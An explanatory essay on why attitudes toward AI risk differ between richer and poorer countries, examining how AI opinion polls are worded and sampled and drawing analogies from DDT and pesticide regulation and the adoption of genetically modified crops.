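# Why attitudes toward AI risk differ between richer and poorer countries

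## The question, and what surveys and risk studies measure

Public attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) differ widely between countries, and some of the difference follows national income, but it is less clear whether people in richer or poorer countries are more wary. The Economics Observatory showed that in recent online polling by the market research company Ipsos, people in every surveyed country with an annual output per head below about $36,000 expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI, while people in richer countries were the most cautious. But in the World Risk Poll of 2021, people in the poorest countries were the most likely to expect AI to do mostly harm, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms*.

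Both results can be sound, because the pollsters asked different questions, several years apart, of different kinds of people in different sets of countries. Everyday words such as "optimism" and "poor country" make those differences easy to miss.

### Benefit, perceived risk, accepted risk and rules

In September 2026, two large polls, each covering 37 countries, came out five days apart. Their headlines seem to clash, but the results are compatible because a person can feel positive about a technology and still expect it to destroy jobs. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reported a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and stressed pessimism about jobs and inequality. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reported a survey by the polling company Gallup that asked people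 how they felt about AI. Positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries, as Chalfant (2026) noted in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*.

At least four attitudes toward AI need to be kept separate. The first is expecting benefits from it. The second is perceiving a risk, which means thinking that a harm is likely or that it would be bad. The third is risk acceptance, which is how much of a perceived risk a person will bear for a given benefit. The fourth is wanting rules, which is a view about what governments and companies should do and is compatible with almost any combination of the other three.

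Gallup ran into the first of these distinctions while drafting its questions, as Lau and Nugroho (2026) recount in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*. In long test interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, its interviewers asked whether AI makes people "more hopeful or more worried" about the future. Many refused to choose. One woman in India said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried, and a business owner in South Africa proudly called ChatGPT his fifteenth employee, then said that AI was going to kill us. Gallup dropped the either/or question and asked about each feeling separately. Ipsos' yearly AI Monitor also finds that excitement and nervousness are now about equally common worldwide, and *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026) reports that the same people often feel both.

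People can perceive the same risk and differ in whether they accept it. Ama and Berta, two invented people, are both ill and both have a free AI health adviser on their phones. They agree that a patient who follows its advice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm. Ama lives two days from the nearest clinic and estimates her chance of serious harm without any advice at 1 in 50. The adviser would cut that risk to a twentieth, so she uses it. Berta can see a doctor the same afternoon and estimates her risk with the doctor at 1 in 10,000. Following the adviser instead would make her risk ten times higher, so she doesn't use it.

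The two women would give a pollster the same answer about how dangerous the adviser is, but Ama would be willing to use it and Berta would not. Ama's willingness would not mean that she had missed the danger, and it would not show what she thinks about rules. She may want strict testing more than Berta does, because she has no doctor to catch the adviser's mistakes.

*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reported that people in wealthy countries where many use AI every day tended to fear more for the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". High use and high worry are paradoxical only if they measure the same attitude. Use is also only a rough guide to acceptance, since an office worker may use a chatbot because an employer requires it.

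Answers to questions about regulation depend heavily on the alternative the pollster offers. In a survey commissioned by Google, Ipsos (2026) found that 58% of respondents leaned toward advancing science through AI innovation and 41% toward regulation to protect industries that AI might affect. Neither option fits someone who wants strict safety tests but cares little about protecting existing industries, so the 58% is a poor measure of opposition to safety rules.

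### Which countries count as poor

The World Bank sorts economies into four income groups by gross national income (GNI) per head, the total income of a country's residents divided by its population. It converts the figures into US dollars by a method that smooths short-term swings in exchange rates, and it adjusts the thresholds for inflation each July. The current thresholds, given in Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026), apply until the end of June 2027.

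| Income group | GNI per head in 2025 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $1,175 or less | Malawi |
| Lower-middle | $1,176 to $4,635 | India, Togo |
| Upper-middle | $4,636 to $14,375 | China, Viet Nam |
| High | More than $14,375 | Singapore, United Arab Emirates, United States |

The income groups are rough categories. Togo left the low-income group in 2026 mainly because a census lowered its estimated population by 11.7%, which raised its measured income per person. Jordan moved up after its statisticians found that its economy was nearly 10% larger than they had thought. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) reports both cases. As a result of such changes, "low-income countries" in a 2021 survey and in a 2026 survey are slightly different sets. A national average also hides how income is spread among a country's people, as Our World in Data's *How does the World Bank classify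 countries by income?* points out. Less than 10% of the world's population now lives in low-income countries, so a worldwide average of opinion would barely move even if everyone in them changed their minds.

Still, the groups have published boundaries, unlike competing labels such as "emerging" economies or markets, which pollsters and companies often use. Google used the term for India and Mexico, where 69% of people were more excited than concerned about AI. Research World's *Trusting the Machine, Fearing the Consequences* (2026) applies it to Paraguay, Morocco and Indonesia. None of these five countries is low-income.

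"Global South" covers a wider and more varied set of countries. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, define it as the countries outside the core of AI production and rule-making. Their definition includes most of the African Union, the small island states of the Pacific, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. They warn against treating these countries as one bloc.

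The labels group some countries differently. The United Arab Emirates is a high-income country that Cai and Guan place in the Global South. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 70.1% of its working-age people use AI, the highest rate in the world, compared with 17.8% worldwide. Singapore is also rich, and its people are strongly optimistic about AI, which makes it the exception in the Ipsos data. But it belongs to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which Cai and Guan also count as part of the Global South, so a comparison of South with North would count Singapore's optimism on the poorer side. China is an upper-middle-income country and one of the two centres of AI development. Of these four countries, only Malawi is poor by every definition, and lists of emerging economies usually leave out countries like it.

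Journalists freely swap the labels for richer and poorer countries. Microsoft (2026) estimates AI use for the Global North and the Global South, and the gap between them widened by 1.5 percentage points in early 2026. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) describes this as a gap between "developed countries" and "the developing world".

Of the two findings at the start, the Ipsos one divides countries at $36,000, adjusted for local prices. That is about the level of Malaysia or Chile, and the World Bank counts Chile as high income. Most of the "poorer" countries below the line are middle-income, and Pew's 2026 comparison is also between high- and middle-income countries. An optimistic result from Malaysia or Mexico is therefore quite weak evidence about attitudes in a low-income country such as Malawi.

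### Who gets asked, and who has an answer

To describe a whole population, a pollster needs a probability sample, in which every adult has a known chance of selection. The Pew Research Center (2025) picks US home addresses at random and invites people there to join its surveys, which gives nearly all adults a chance of selection. Many participants answer online, but this is still a probability sample because their addresses were chosen at random.

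An online panel is a pool of internet users who have signed up to take surveys, so it excludes people without internet access. Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 21,000 adults in 21 countries online for the Google survey. In Germany or Japan, such a sample can resemble the population fairly closely. In India it will lean toward people who are more urban, educated and affluent than average, and in the poorest countries it would miss most adults. In 2021, only 22% of people in low-income countries had used the internet in the previous 30 days, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022), though that share will have risen since.

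Leaving out people without internet access can skew a survey's results, because their views on AI differed from those of people with access in 2021. Pollsters often summarize answers with a net score, the percentage giving one answer minus the percentage giving the opposite answer. Among people worldwide with internet access, 44% said that AI would mostly help people in their country and 26% said that it would mostly harm them, a net score of +18. Among people without access, 28% said it would mostly help and 32% said it would mostly harm, a net score of −4.

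In a hypothetical country where 22% of adults have access and both groups' answers match those worldwide averages, the net score for the whole population would be 0.22 × 18 + 0.78 × (−4), or about +1. A pollster using an online panel would report +18. The real bias will vary from place to place, but an error of that size is enough to make an evenly divided public look enthusiastic.

Weighting only partly corrects for a panel that has too few people with little schooling. The pollster can count each of them more heavily, but those who are online differ from those who are not. Among all people with primary education or less, 34% expected AI to mostly help, compared with 43% of those with internet access.

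Another weakness of net scores is that they leave out people who take neither side. A country where 60% expect help and 40% expect harm scores +20, and so does one where 30% expect help, 10% expect harm and 60% do not know. In 2021, 30% of people worldwide had no opinion on AI or did not know, and the proportion was higher among people without internet access (38%) than among those with it (27%).

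Many people have also heard little or nothing about AI. *How People Around the World View AI* (HispanicAd, 2025) reports that a median of 14% of adults across the 25 countries Pew surveyed in 2025 had heard nothing about it. About half of adults in Japan, Germany and France had heard a lot, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya, according to Futurism's coverage of the Pew results. Neither India nor Kenya is in the lowest income group.

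Pollsters differ in how they handle people who have never heard of AI. Gallup now asks first whether a person has heard of AI, and skips the attitude questions for anyone who has not. Suppose that 40% of a country's adults have never heard of AI and that half of the rest feel hopeful. A journalist could accurately report the hopeful share as 50% of those asked or 30% of all adults. The two figures would be almost the same in a country where nearly everyone has heard of AI, so the choice of base affects results most in the poorest countries, where fewer people have heard of it.

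In the 2021 poll, interviewers instead asked everyone the question and briefly described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own". Answers to that wording call for some caution, because in Gallup's later test interviews abstract definitions confused people and most participants took "AI" to mean chatbots, which few people anywhere had used in 2021. A person who feared thinking robots in 2021 may therefore hardly disagree with a person who likes ChatGPT now.

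### Everyday harm, catastrophe and the builders of frontier AI

Everyday harms of AI include fraud, lost jobs and unfair decisions about loans. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on a global scale, up to human extinction. Gil (2026) noted in *Americans Are a Lot More Worried About AI* that some researchers inside AI companies have warned that the chance of extinction is above zero. Members of the public mention both kinds of danger when pollsters give them the chance. In a poll reported by GZERO Media (2026), job losses, misuse by bad actors and loss of human control over AI were among the most common fears. But a question about whether AI will "mostly harm" people in the respondent's country combines both kinds, and someone who answers yes may be thinking only of everyday harms such as lost jobs.

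High use of chatbots in a country is poor evidence that its people accept catastrophic risk. Ama could weigh the benefits and dangers to herself and then decide. But a global catastrophe would reach Malawi even if nobody there had ever used AI, and people there could not lower the risk by giving up chatbots.

Few people can lower the risk from frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. In late 2026 the leading builders are three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are some months behind. Money is even more concentrated. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, according to figures Cai and Guan cite from Stanford University's AI Index. Cai and Guan count about 260 data centres in all of Africa, less than 6% of the American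 total. No low-income or lower-middle-income country has a company at the frontier.

Any agreement to slow or restrict frontier AI would therefore depend on decisions made in very few places, but its burdens and protection would extend to all the others. Such an agreement has normative legitimacy if it has the right to be obeyed, whatever people think of it. It has sociological legitimacy if the people living under it believe it has that right, and pollsters can measure that belief.

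## Pesticides since the 1940s: bans, exemptions and exports

Richer and poorer countries have clashed before over rules for a dangerous technology. The history of pesticides only partly supports the theory that need makes risk acceptable. In the best-known case, the United States banned the insecticide DDT after getting rid of malaria, while countries that still had malaria kept using it. But some people at high risk of malaria objected to DDT, and Sri Lanka, then a poor country, banned several other pesticides because they were killing too many people.

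### DDT and malaria

From the 1940s, health workers sprayed DDT on the inside walls of houses, where it kept killing mosquitoes for months, and farmers sprayed it on crops. DDT breaks down slowly, spreads widely and builds up in the fat of animals and people.

In June 1972 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cancelled nearly all remaining American uses of DDT. EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972) lists the exceptions as public health, quarantine, a few minor crops and exports. Americans lost little from the ban, because the country had eliminated malaria about twenty years earlier and farmers were already using less DDT as insects became resistant and better products went on sale. According to EPA's *DDT Regulatory History*, exports rose from 12% of American production in 1950 to 67% in 1969, and the US aid agency and the United Nations bought large quantities for malaria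 control.

KwaZulu-Natal, a South African province bordering Mozambique, had more to lose from giving up DDT. South Africa began spraying houses with DDT in 1946 and wiped out *Anopheles funestus*, one of the main mosquitoes carrying malaria there. From 1971 to 1996 the country rarely recorded more than 10,000 malaria cases a year, according to *The feasibility of malaria elimination in South Africa*. In 1996 KwaZulu-Natal replaced DDT with deltamethrin, a pyrethroid insecticide that had seemed to work equally well. In *Malaria control in South Africa 2000–2010*, Moonasar, Nuthulaganti and colleagues (2012) attribute the change to communities' negative views of DDT.

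Malaria then surged in the province, from about 600 cases in 1991–92 to more than 30,000 in 1999–2000, according to Duffy and Mutabingwa's *Rolling Back a Malaria Epidemic in South Africa* (2005). Researchers found that *A. funestus* had come back and that pyrethroids no longer reliably killed it, though DDT still did. The province returned to DDT in March 2000. Moonasar and colleagues report 41,786 cases and 340 deaths for that year, 9,473 cases for 2001, and 380 cases and 5 deaths for 2010.

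Several other things changed at nearly the same time, so DDT may not account for the whole recovery, nor its absence for the whole epidemic.

| Date | Change in or near KwaZulu-Natal |
|---|---|
| 1996 | The province replaces DDT with a pyrethroid |
| 1999 | Researchers find *A. funestus* that survives pyrethroids |
| 2000 | The standard malaria drug cures only 11% of patients in a trial |
| March 2000 | Spray teams return to DDT in mud, reed and wood houses |
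| October 2000 | House spraying begins in southern Mozambique |
| January 2001 | Clinics switch to a new drug, which cures 99% of patients in a 2002 trial |

Barnes, Durrheim and colleagues (2005), in *Effect of Artemether-Lumefantrine Policy and Improved Vector Control on Malaria Burden*, concluded that nobody can accurately divide the credit between mosquito control and the new drug, because the authorities deliberately introduced them close together. Duffy and Mutabingwa point out that the sharp fall in malaria began before the drug arrived, which supports crediting DDT. But on Thailand's north-western border, malaria fell by 47% in a year after a similar change of drug, with no change in mosquito control. Weather is a poor explanation, because Craig, Kleinschmidt and colleagues (2004), in *Exploring 30 years of malaria case data in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa*, found that climate could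 explain year-to-year swings but not the long-term trend.

DDT very probably helped to end the epidemic in KwaZulu-Natal, since it killed a mosquito that the replacement insecticide did not. The episode is much weaker evidence that malaria returns wherever a country gives up DDT, because both the replacement insecticide and the malaria medicine had failed there.

The return to DDT was only partial. Even during the epidemic, spray teams kept using pyrethroids in houses with painted or plastered walls, which made up at least 40% of homesteads in the study area, because DDT left an unsightly residue on those walls.

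### The Stockholm exemption

Governments faced the same conflict when they negotiated the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on chemicals that persist in the environment. The treaty, adopted in 2001 and in force since 2004, restricts DDT worldwide but exempts its use against insects that carry disease.

Under the Stockholm Convention, a government that wants to make or use DDT must join a public register. It may spray DDT only for disease control, following World Health Organization (WHO) guidance, and only where it has no safe, effective and affordable alternative. Every three years it must report how much it used and under what conditions, on a form described in the convention's *DDT Questionnaires*. Experts review the reports every two years, and the member governments then decide whether anyone still needs DDT. The exemption therefore has no fixed end date, but the governments using it must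 keep justifying it, an arrangement that negotiators of other treaties could copy.

Countries have given different reasons for joining the DDT register, which appears in the Stockholm Convention's *Acceptable Purposes*. Zambia wanted to use DDT until it had an effective and affordable alternative. Botswana had switched to pyrethroids in 1998, partly because people complained that DDT stained their walls, but it wanted the option of returning to DDT if the mosquito *A. funestus* invaded. Twenty-one countries have registered since 2004, and eight have withdrawn.

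Yearly DDT use fell from a peak of 6,170 tonnes in 2008 to 369 tonnes in 2023, when only India, South Africa and Zimbabwe still sprayed it, according to *DDT* (van den Berg, Amwele and colleagues, 2025). The treaty was not the only cause. Several governments stopped because mosquitoes had become resistant, and most of the recent decline happened in India.

The remaining obstacle is largely the price of the substitutes. The newest insecticides cost 2.2 to 4.3 times as much as DDT. They make up about a quarter of the cost of a spraying programme, which averaged $7.69 a year for each person protected in 13 African countries. Using them instead of DDT therefore adds roughly $1.00 to $1.50 per person. A rich donor could easily cover that, but South Africa pays for its spraying entirely from its own budget. Worldwide malaria funding in 2023 was $4 billion, less than half of what the WHO's strategy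 required. As costs rose and budgets stagnated, the share of people at risk who lived in sprayed houses fell from 5.3% in 2010 to 1.6% in 2023. A ban on DDT without funding for substitutes could easily have left more houses unsprayed.

The WHO found that exposure to DDT in some sprayed areas exceeded levels of potential concern, particularly for unborn children, breastfed babies and the workers who spray it. Van den Berg and colleagues, several of whom sit on the treaty's expert group, think that countries could have given up DDT sooner with earlier targeted help. India's case supports this view. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, helped the state-owned company that makes DDT move into mosquito nets and a bacterial insecticide, and India planned to stop spraying DDT in 2025.

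In 2025 the Stockholm Convention's member governments concluded that some countries may need to keep using DDT, but "only in very specific settings". They will reconsider the question in 2027, according to the convention's *Eleventh Expert Group Meeting on DDT*.

Exemptions can also cover far more than urgent needs. Down To Earth's *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention* reported that governments at the same 2025 meeting listed the insecticide chlorpyrifos for elimination but exempted 22 uses. Most of these uses protect crops, from barley to cacao. According to AgriBusiness Global's *India*, an association of Indian pesticide manufacturers led the opposition to a stricter listing, with the Indian government's support. The association cited the cost per hectare and the circumstances of farmers in developing countries. It may be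 right about some crops, but its members also profit from the exemption, so its claims are not good evidence of what farmers want.

### Prior informed consent and exports from the European Union

Another treaty, the Rotterdam Convention of 1998, regulates trade in hazardous chemicals without banning them. Its main tool is prior informed consent. For each chemical on the treaty's list, a government declares whether it will accept imports, refuse them or accept them with conditions, and exporting countries must make their companies comply with that decision. If a country has banned a chemical that is not on the list, it must still notify the importing government before the first export and once a year after that. Members add chemicals to the list by consensus, so a few governments have been able to keep the weedkiller paraquat off it for years.

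A government gives the consent, and a farmer who buys the product in a village shop has no say in it. The farmer may never learn that the product is banned in the country where it is made.

In 2024, companies in the European Union (EU) gave notice under these rules of exports totalling almost 122,000 tonnes of pesticides that EU farmers may not use, up from about 81,600 tonnes in 2018. The total more than doubled if the 2018 figure excludes the United Kingdom, which was by far the largest exporter that year and has since left the EU. Unearthed, which is Greenpeace UK's journalism project, and the Swiss campaign group Public Eye obtained the notices through freedom of information requests. Their joint investigation produced Unearthed's *EU banned pesticide trade expands despite promises* (2025) and Public Eye's *Sharp rise in EU export trade in banned pesticides*. The figures are companies'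 forecasts, so the amounts shipped may differ, and in most cases they give the weight of whole mixtures rather than of the banned ingredient.

According to Human Rights Watch's *The EU's Double Standard on Toxic Pesticides* (2025), three-quarters of the EU's exports of pesticides banned in the EU went to low- and middle-income countries in 2024. Unearthed put the share for 2018 at more than half. By either figure, other rich countries buy a good deal of what the EU has banned. Rich countries also differ in which pesticides they ban, and differences in how much they need them cannot be the whole reason.

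The European Commission promised in 2020 to end the practice and planned to propose a law by the end of 2023. Human Rights Watch reported in October 2025 that progress had halted.

A country with different pests and crops may reasonably weigh a pesticide differently, and its government is free to refuse the import. This defence of the trade works best for chemicals whose main danger is to, say, European wildlife. Where the danger is to the person spraying, it is usually greater in the importing country, because a European farmer may spray from a closed tractor cab, while a smallholder often walks through the field with a tank on his back.

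### Sri Lanka's bans

Pesticide poisoning accounts for up to a fifth of suicides worldwide. In 1995 Sri Lanka had the world's highest suicide rate, about 47 per 100,000 people, and pesticides caused most of those deaths, according to *Prospective policy analysis*. Highly toxic products were common in farming households. Many people who poison themselves do so during a short crisis, and their survival depends heavily on how toxic the nearest product is.

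Sri Lanka banned three of the most dangerous insecticides in 1995 and 1998, and phased out three more pesticides between 2008 and 2011. Its suicide rate fell to 24 per 100,000 by 2005 and to 14.3 by 2015. *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka* cites an estimate that the rate has fallen by 70% since 1995, mainly because of pesticide regulation, saving 93,000 lives.

The later bans seem to have saved lives without leading many people to turn to other methods. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* compared deaths after these bans with the trend before them. Between 2011 and 2015 the rate of pesticide suicides halved, from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000, while the rate for all other methods rose only from 9.9 to 10.1. In 2015 there were about 937 fewer pesticide suicides than expected from the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 574 to 1,389.

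Hospitals also improved over these years and the government adopted a wider prevention strategy, so the bans cannot be credited with every life saved. *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues, 2024) studied 79,780 patients in hospital after poisoning themselves. After the bans on highly hazardous pesticides, the proportion of patients who had taken pesticides fell by 18%, and the death rate among those patients fell by 67%. Bans on pesticides of low toxicity were not followed by fewer poisonings, and the death rate rose. Better hospitals would not explain this difference between the two kinds of ban.

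Manuweera, Eddleston and colleagues (2008), in *Do Targeted Bans of Insecticides to Prevent Deaths from Self-Poisoning*, found no drop in farm yields after the bans of 1995 and 1998. On the simple theory, a poor farming country should have found these bans too expensive. National figures could hide losses on particular farms or crops, but a large loss would probably have shown up. Farmers switched to less toxic insecticides.

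In the spring of 2021 President Gotabaya Rajapaksa's government, which was short of foreign currency, stopped imports of synthetic fertilisers and pesticides almost overnight, in the name of organic farming. Farmers did not have enough organic substitutes. The government reversed the policy in November, but the next main rice harvest still fell by more than a third. Most of that loss probably came from the lack of fertiliser, so it does not show what a sudden ban on pesticides alone would do. The earlier bans had removed a few products at a time and left farmers with others that worked.

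### Accepting a risk or having no alternative

Accidental pesticide poisoning is far more common than deliberate poisoning but kills far fewer people. *Worldwide unintentional acute pesticide poisonings* (Boedeker, Watts and colleagues, 2026) estimates 402 to 433 million accidental cases a year, almost all of them non-fatal cases among farmers and farm workers, and about 11,000 deaths. About half of the non-fatal cases are in southern Asia, 14% in south-eastern Asia, 11% in eastern Africa and less than 1% in Europe.

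This is the best estimate there is, but it is shaky. Its authors belong to Pesticide Action Network, which campaigns against hazardous pesticides. A journal retracted their previous estimate, of 385 million, despite their protests, after criticism that included an industry *Letter to the editor*. The new estimate changes little when they leave out the kinds of survey that critics had objected to. A bigger problem is that most surveys asked farmers to report their own symptoms, such as headache or nausea, which have many other causes. In one randomised trial, such symptoms were common both among farmers who sprayed an insecticide and among those who sprayed a plant extract as a placebo. Survey results also depend heavily on the definition of poisoning. Surveys that required at least two symptoms classed 20% of farmers as poisoned on average, compared with 50% for those that required only one,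 though only seven surveys used the stricter rule.

Differences in method also explain part of the gap in pesticide poisoning rates between rich and poor countries. The American rate of 0.04% comes from records that probably miss most cases. Surveys in Spain and Portugal found rates of 30% and 34%, above China's 11% but well below India's 74%. Cases are still probably concentrated in poorer countries, because most of the world's farmers live there and many lack protective equipment.

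Continuing to spray does not mean that these farmers accept the risk. A farmer who cannot read the label, or who blames a headache on the sun, may not know about the danger. Others know about it but can do little. A hired worker who refuses to spray, for example, may lose the day's pay. The international code of conduct on pesticides advises small farmers and farm workers in hot climates to avoid products that require uncomfortable, expensive or scarce protective gear, which implies that many will spray without it.

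One way to tell whether farmers accept a pesticide's danger or only lack alternatives is to offer them a safer option that works about as well for about the same price, and see who switches. This could be a less toxic insecticide or, for some crops, a genetically modified variety that needs less spraying. Sri Lanka's early bans came close to this test, although they forced farmers to switch. Yields held up, so the farmers had not needed the more dangerous pesticides to get the same harvests. Their earlier purchases are therefore poor evidence of how much danger they would have accepted for a good crop.

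Zimbabwe's use of DDT is harder to interpret. Its government intends to make DDT the last option, but it also considers cost, and the newer insecticides cost more. If a donor paid the extra dollar or so per person and Zimbabwe switched, its present use would reflect its budget more than tolerance of DDT's risks. If it kept spraying DDT anyway, perhaps to slow mosquitoes' resistance to the other insecticides, that would look more like acceptance of those risks.

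A poor farmer who buys a cheap, dangerous pesticide has chosen it from the options she has, which is a good reason not to take it away before an alternative is available. But her choice doesn't show whether she would oppose a ban that came with an affordable substitute.

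## Genetically modified crops since the 1990s: who adopted and who refused

From the mid-1990s, seed companies sold genetically modified (GM) crops that needed less spraying or weeding. Many farmers in poorer countries were eager to plant them, but their governments and courts were often more reluctant. Need helps explain why the farmers wanted the seed, but it is a much weaker explanation of why Zambia refused GM maize during a food crisis, or why Kenya was still enforcing a ban on GM imports during the drought of 2026.

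Two traits account for most GM crops. Bt crops carry a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, so the plant makes a protein that kills certain caterpillars when they eat it. ISAAA, an organisation that promotes GM crops, states in *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) that mammals lack the gut receptors the protein acts on. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a particular weedkiller, usually glyphosate, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. Bt crops mainly protect the harvest and reduce insecticide use, while herbicide tolerance mainly saves labour.

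### Opinion surveys from 2000 to 2020

In 2000 the polling company Environics International asked about 35,000 people in 34 countries whether the benefits of GM food crops that need no chemical pesticides or herbicides outweigh the risk. About three-fifths of respondents outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, agreed, compared with two-fifths inside it, according to *Public attitudes to agricultural biotechnology*, a review by the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization. Agreement ranged from 81% in Indonesia to 22% in France, with Japan at 33%.

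Support was higher in poorer countries on average, but Africa was an exception. Slightly less than half of Africans agreed, compared with almost three-fifths of people in the Americas, Asia and Oceania. Income also did not predict support within Europe, where 55% agreed in the Netherlands but only 22% in Greece, which was poorer. Familiarity may matter too, because the OECD countries with the most agreement tended to be those that already grew GM crops: Canada, Mexico and the United States.

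Environics named a benefit in its question and asked people to weigh it against the risk, so the answers come close to measuring risk acceptance. They don't show that people thought the crops were harmless or had no other objection to them. In a follow-up question, more than half of respondents in every country except China agreed that modifying the genes of plants or animals is morally wrong. Ipsos' *Significant Knowledge Gap In Debate Over Modified Foods* (2000) reported less favorable results from a poll of 5,000 adults the same year, in which more consumers thought that the risks of GM food outweighed the benefits than the reverse.

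Between October 2019 and March 2020, the Pew Research Center asked representative samples in 20 places whether GM foods are safe to eat. Its report, *Many publics around world doubt safety of genetically modified foods* (2020), gives median shares of 48% for "unsafe", 13% for "safe" and 37% for people who did not know enough to say. In India 58% said "unsafe", about the same as in South Korea (57%) and Italy (62%). Australians were evenly split, with 31% giving each answer. The Genetic Literacy Project, a website that favours crop biotechnology, reported that only 29% of Dutch respondents said "unsafe" and half did not know.

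These figures provide no evidence that people in poorer countries are more likely to consider GM food safe, but they are a weak test. India was the only one of the 20 places surveyed that was below the upper-middle-income group, and Pew surveyed nobody in Africa.

In 2001, Environics found that more than 75% of consumers in China and India would buy GM food if it were more nutritious. Indian opinion may have soured by 2020, after a long public fight over a GM vegetable. But the 2001 and 2020 results may be compatible, because a person can doubt that a food is safe and still buy it to improve a child's diet. The surveys support the idea that people in many poorer countries would accept more risk for a stated benefit, but offer little support for the idea that they perceived less risk.

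### Cotton and aubergines in South Asia

Farmers in Gujarat, in western India, were growing Bt cotton before their government had approved any Bt crop. In 2001 bollworms, the caterpillars that eat cotton bolls, ruined many fields, but a hybrid called Navbharat 151 survived well. Tests then showed that it contained a Bt gene belonging to the American company Monsanto. Farmers had planted roughly 10,000 hectares of it. The national regulator ordered the crop destroyed, but farmers had already picked and sold much of the cotton, and the state government was reluctant to burn the rest.

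India approved Monsanto's Bt hybrids in March 2002. Herring's *Stealth Seeds* (2007) describes how farmers and small seed producers kept breeding and trading unapproved versions, which cost less. Few of the buyers in 2001 are likely to have known that their seed was genetically modified, so those first plantings show little about the risks they would accept. Their purchases after the news became public are better evidence. Within about a decade, Bt cotton covered more than 90% of India's cotton land.

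Whether farmers were right to want Bt cotton depends partly on the years studied. In *Economic impacts and impact dynamics of Bt cotton in India*, Kathage and Qaim (2012) followed 533 farming households through four rounds of interviews between 2002 and 2008. Because better farmers may adopt new seed sooner, which would make the seed look better than it is, they compared each household with itself over time to cancel out lasting differences in skill or soil. They found that Bt cotton raised yields per acre by 24% and profits by 50%. Households that adopted it also spent 18% more on consumption in 2006–2008. The method cannot remove differences that accompany the seed, such as a farmer taking more care of a field planted with expensive seed.

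*A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) combined 147 studies from around the world and found that, on average, GM crops raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68%, and cut pesticide use by 37%. Yields and profits rose more in developing countries than in rich ones. This fits the theory of need quite well, since farmers had the most to gain in poorer countries, where insects often destroyed more of the crop. But most of the data came from the early years of adoption, before insects had had much time to evolve resistance.

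In *Long-term impacts of Bt cotton in India*, Kranthi and Stone (2020) use about twenty years of national and state figures to argue that Bt cotton contributed little to the rise in India's cotton yields. Much of the increase came before most farmers had adopted Bt seed, and farmers were also using more fertiliser, more irrigation and new insecticides. Yields then stagnated. Insecticide use fell at first, but the pink bollworm became resistant to the Bt proteins and other insects multiplied. By 2018 farmers were spending over a third more per hectare on insecticide than before Bt cotton arrived.

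National trends do not separate causes well when those causes changed together, and they can't show what would have happened without Bt seed. The household data are better evidence for the first years, and they show a real gain. But Kathage and Qaim's interviews stopped in 2008, so they cannot test Kranthi and Stone's claim that the gain did not last. Farmers who bought Bt seed in 2004 probably made a good choice, but by 2018 there may have been little other seed to buy.

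India's government was much warier of a GM food. In October 2009 its regulatory committee cleared Bt brinjal, an aubergine that resists the fruit and shoot borer, a caterpillar that growers control with heavy spraying. In February 2010 the environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, stopped it after public meetings in seven cities. He cited opposition from state governments, the lack of independent long-term tests and public distrust, and saw no overriding urgency to introduce the crop. The last reason is in effect an argument from need, since India was not short of aubergines. In April 2024 India still allowed no GM food crop, and its Supreme Court had put a GM mustard on hold, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Rollout of Vitamin A enhanced GMO Golden Rice in the Philippines blocked* (2024). In 2019 a farmers' union in Maharashtra publicly planted unapproved GM seed in protest.

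Bangladesh, which was poorer than India, approved Bt brinjal in October 2013, with the same inserted gene as India's. A state institute bred the local varieties, and farmers could save the seed, so fear of dependence on a seed company was weaker there. By 2018, about 27,000 farmers were growing the crop.

Bangladesh also produced some of the strongest evidence on any GM crop. *The Impacts of GM Foods* (Ahmed, Hoddinott and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial with about 1,200 farmers in 200 villages. Farmers in half the villages received a Bt variety, and the rest received the same variety without the gene. The Bt growers' yields were about 50% higher, and they spent over a third less on pesticides. Because the seed was assigned at random, these differences cannot be explained by better farmers choosing the better seed. But the trial covered a single season with close support from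 agricultural advisers, so it does not show how long the advantage lasts.

### Zambia's refusal and the Cartagena Protocol

In 2002 drought and poor harvests left millions of people in southern Africa short of food. The United States offered maize, some of it GM. Zambia had between two and three million people in need, but President Levy Mwanawasa refused the maize and called it poison. A team of Zambian scientists toured South Africa, Europe and the United States, then advised the government to keep refusing. Zimbabwe and Mozambique accepted GM maize if it was milled first, so that farmers could not plant it. Zambia refused even milled maize, so its concerns went beyond farmers planting the grain.

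Aid agencies found other food for Zambia, and the 2003 harvest was much better. Hungry Zambians had no vote on their president's decision to refuse the maize, and villagers in at least one place looted a store of it. The decision therefore seems to be poor evidence of the risks they would have accepted.

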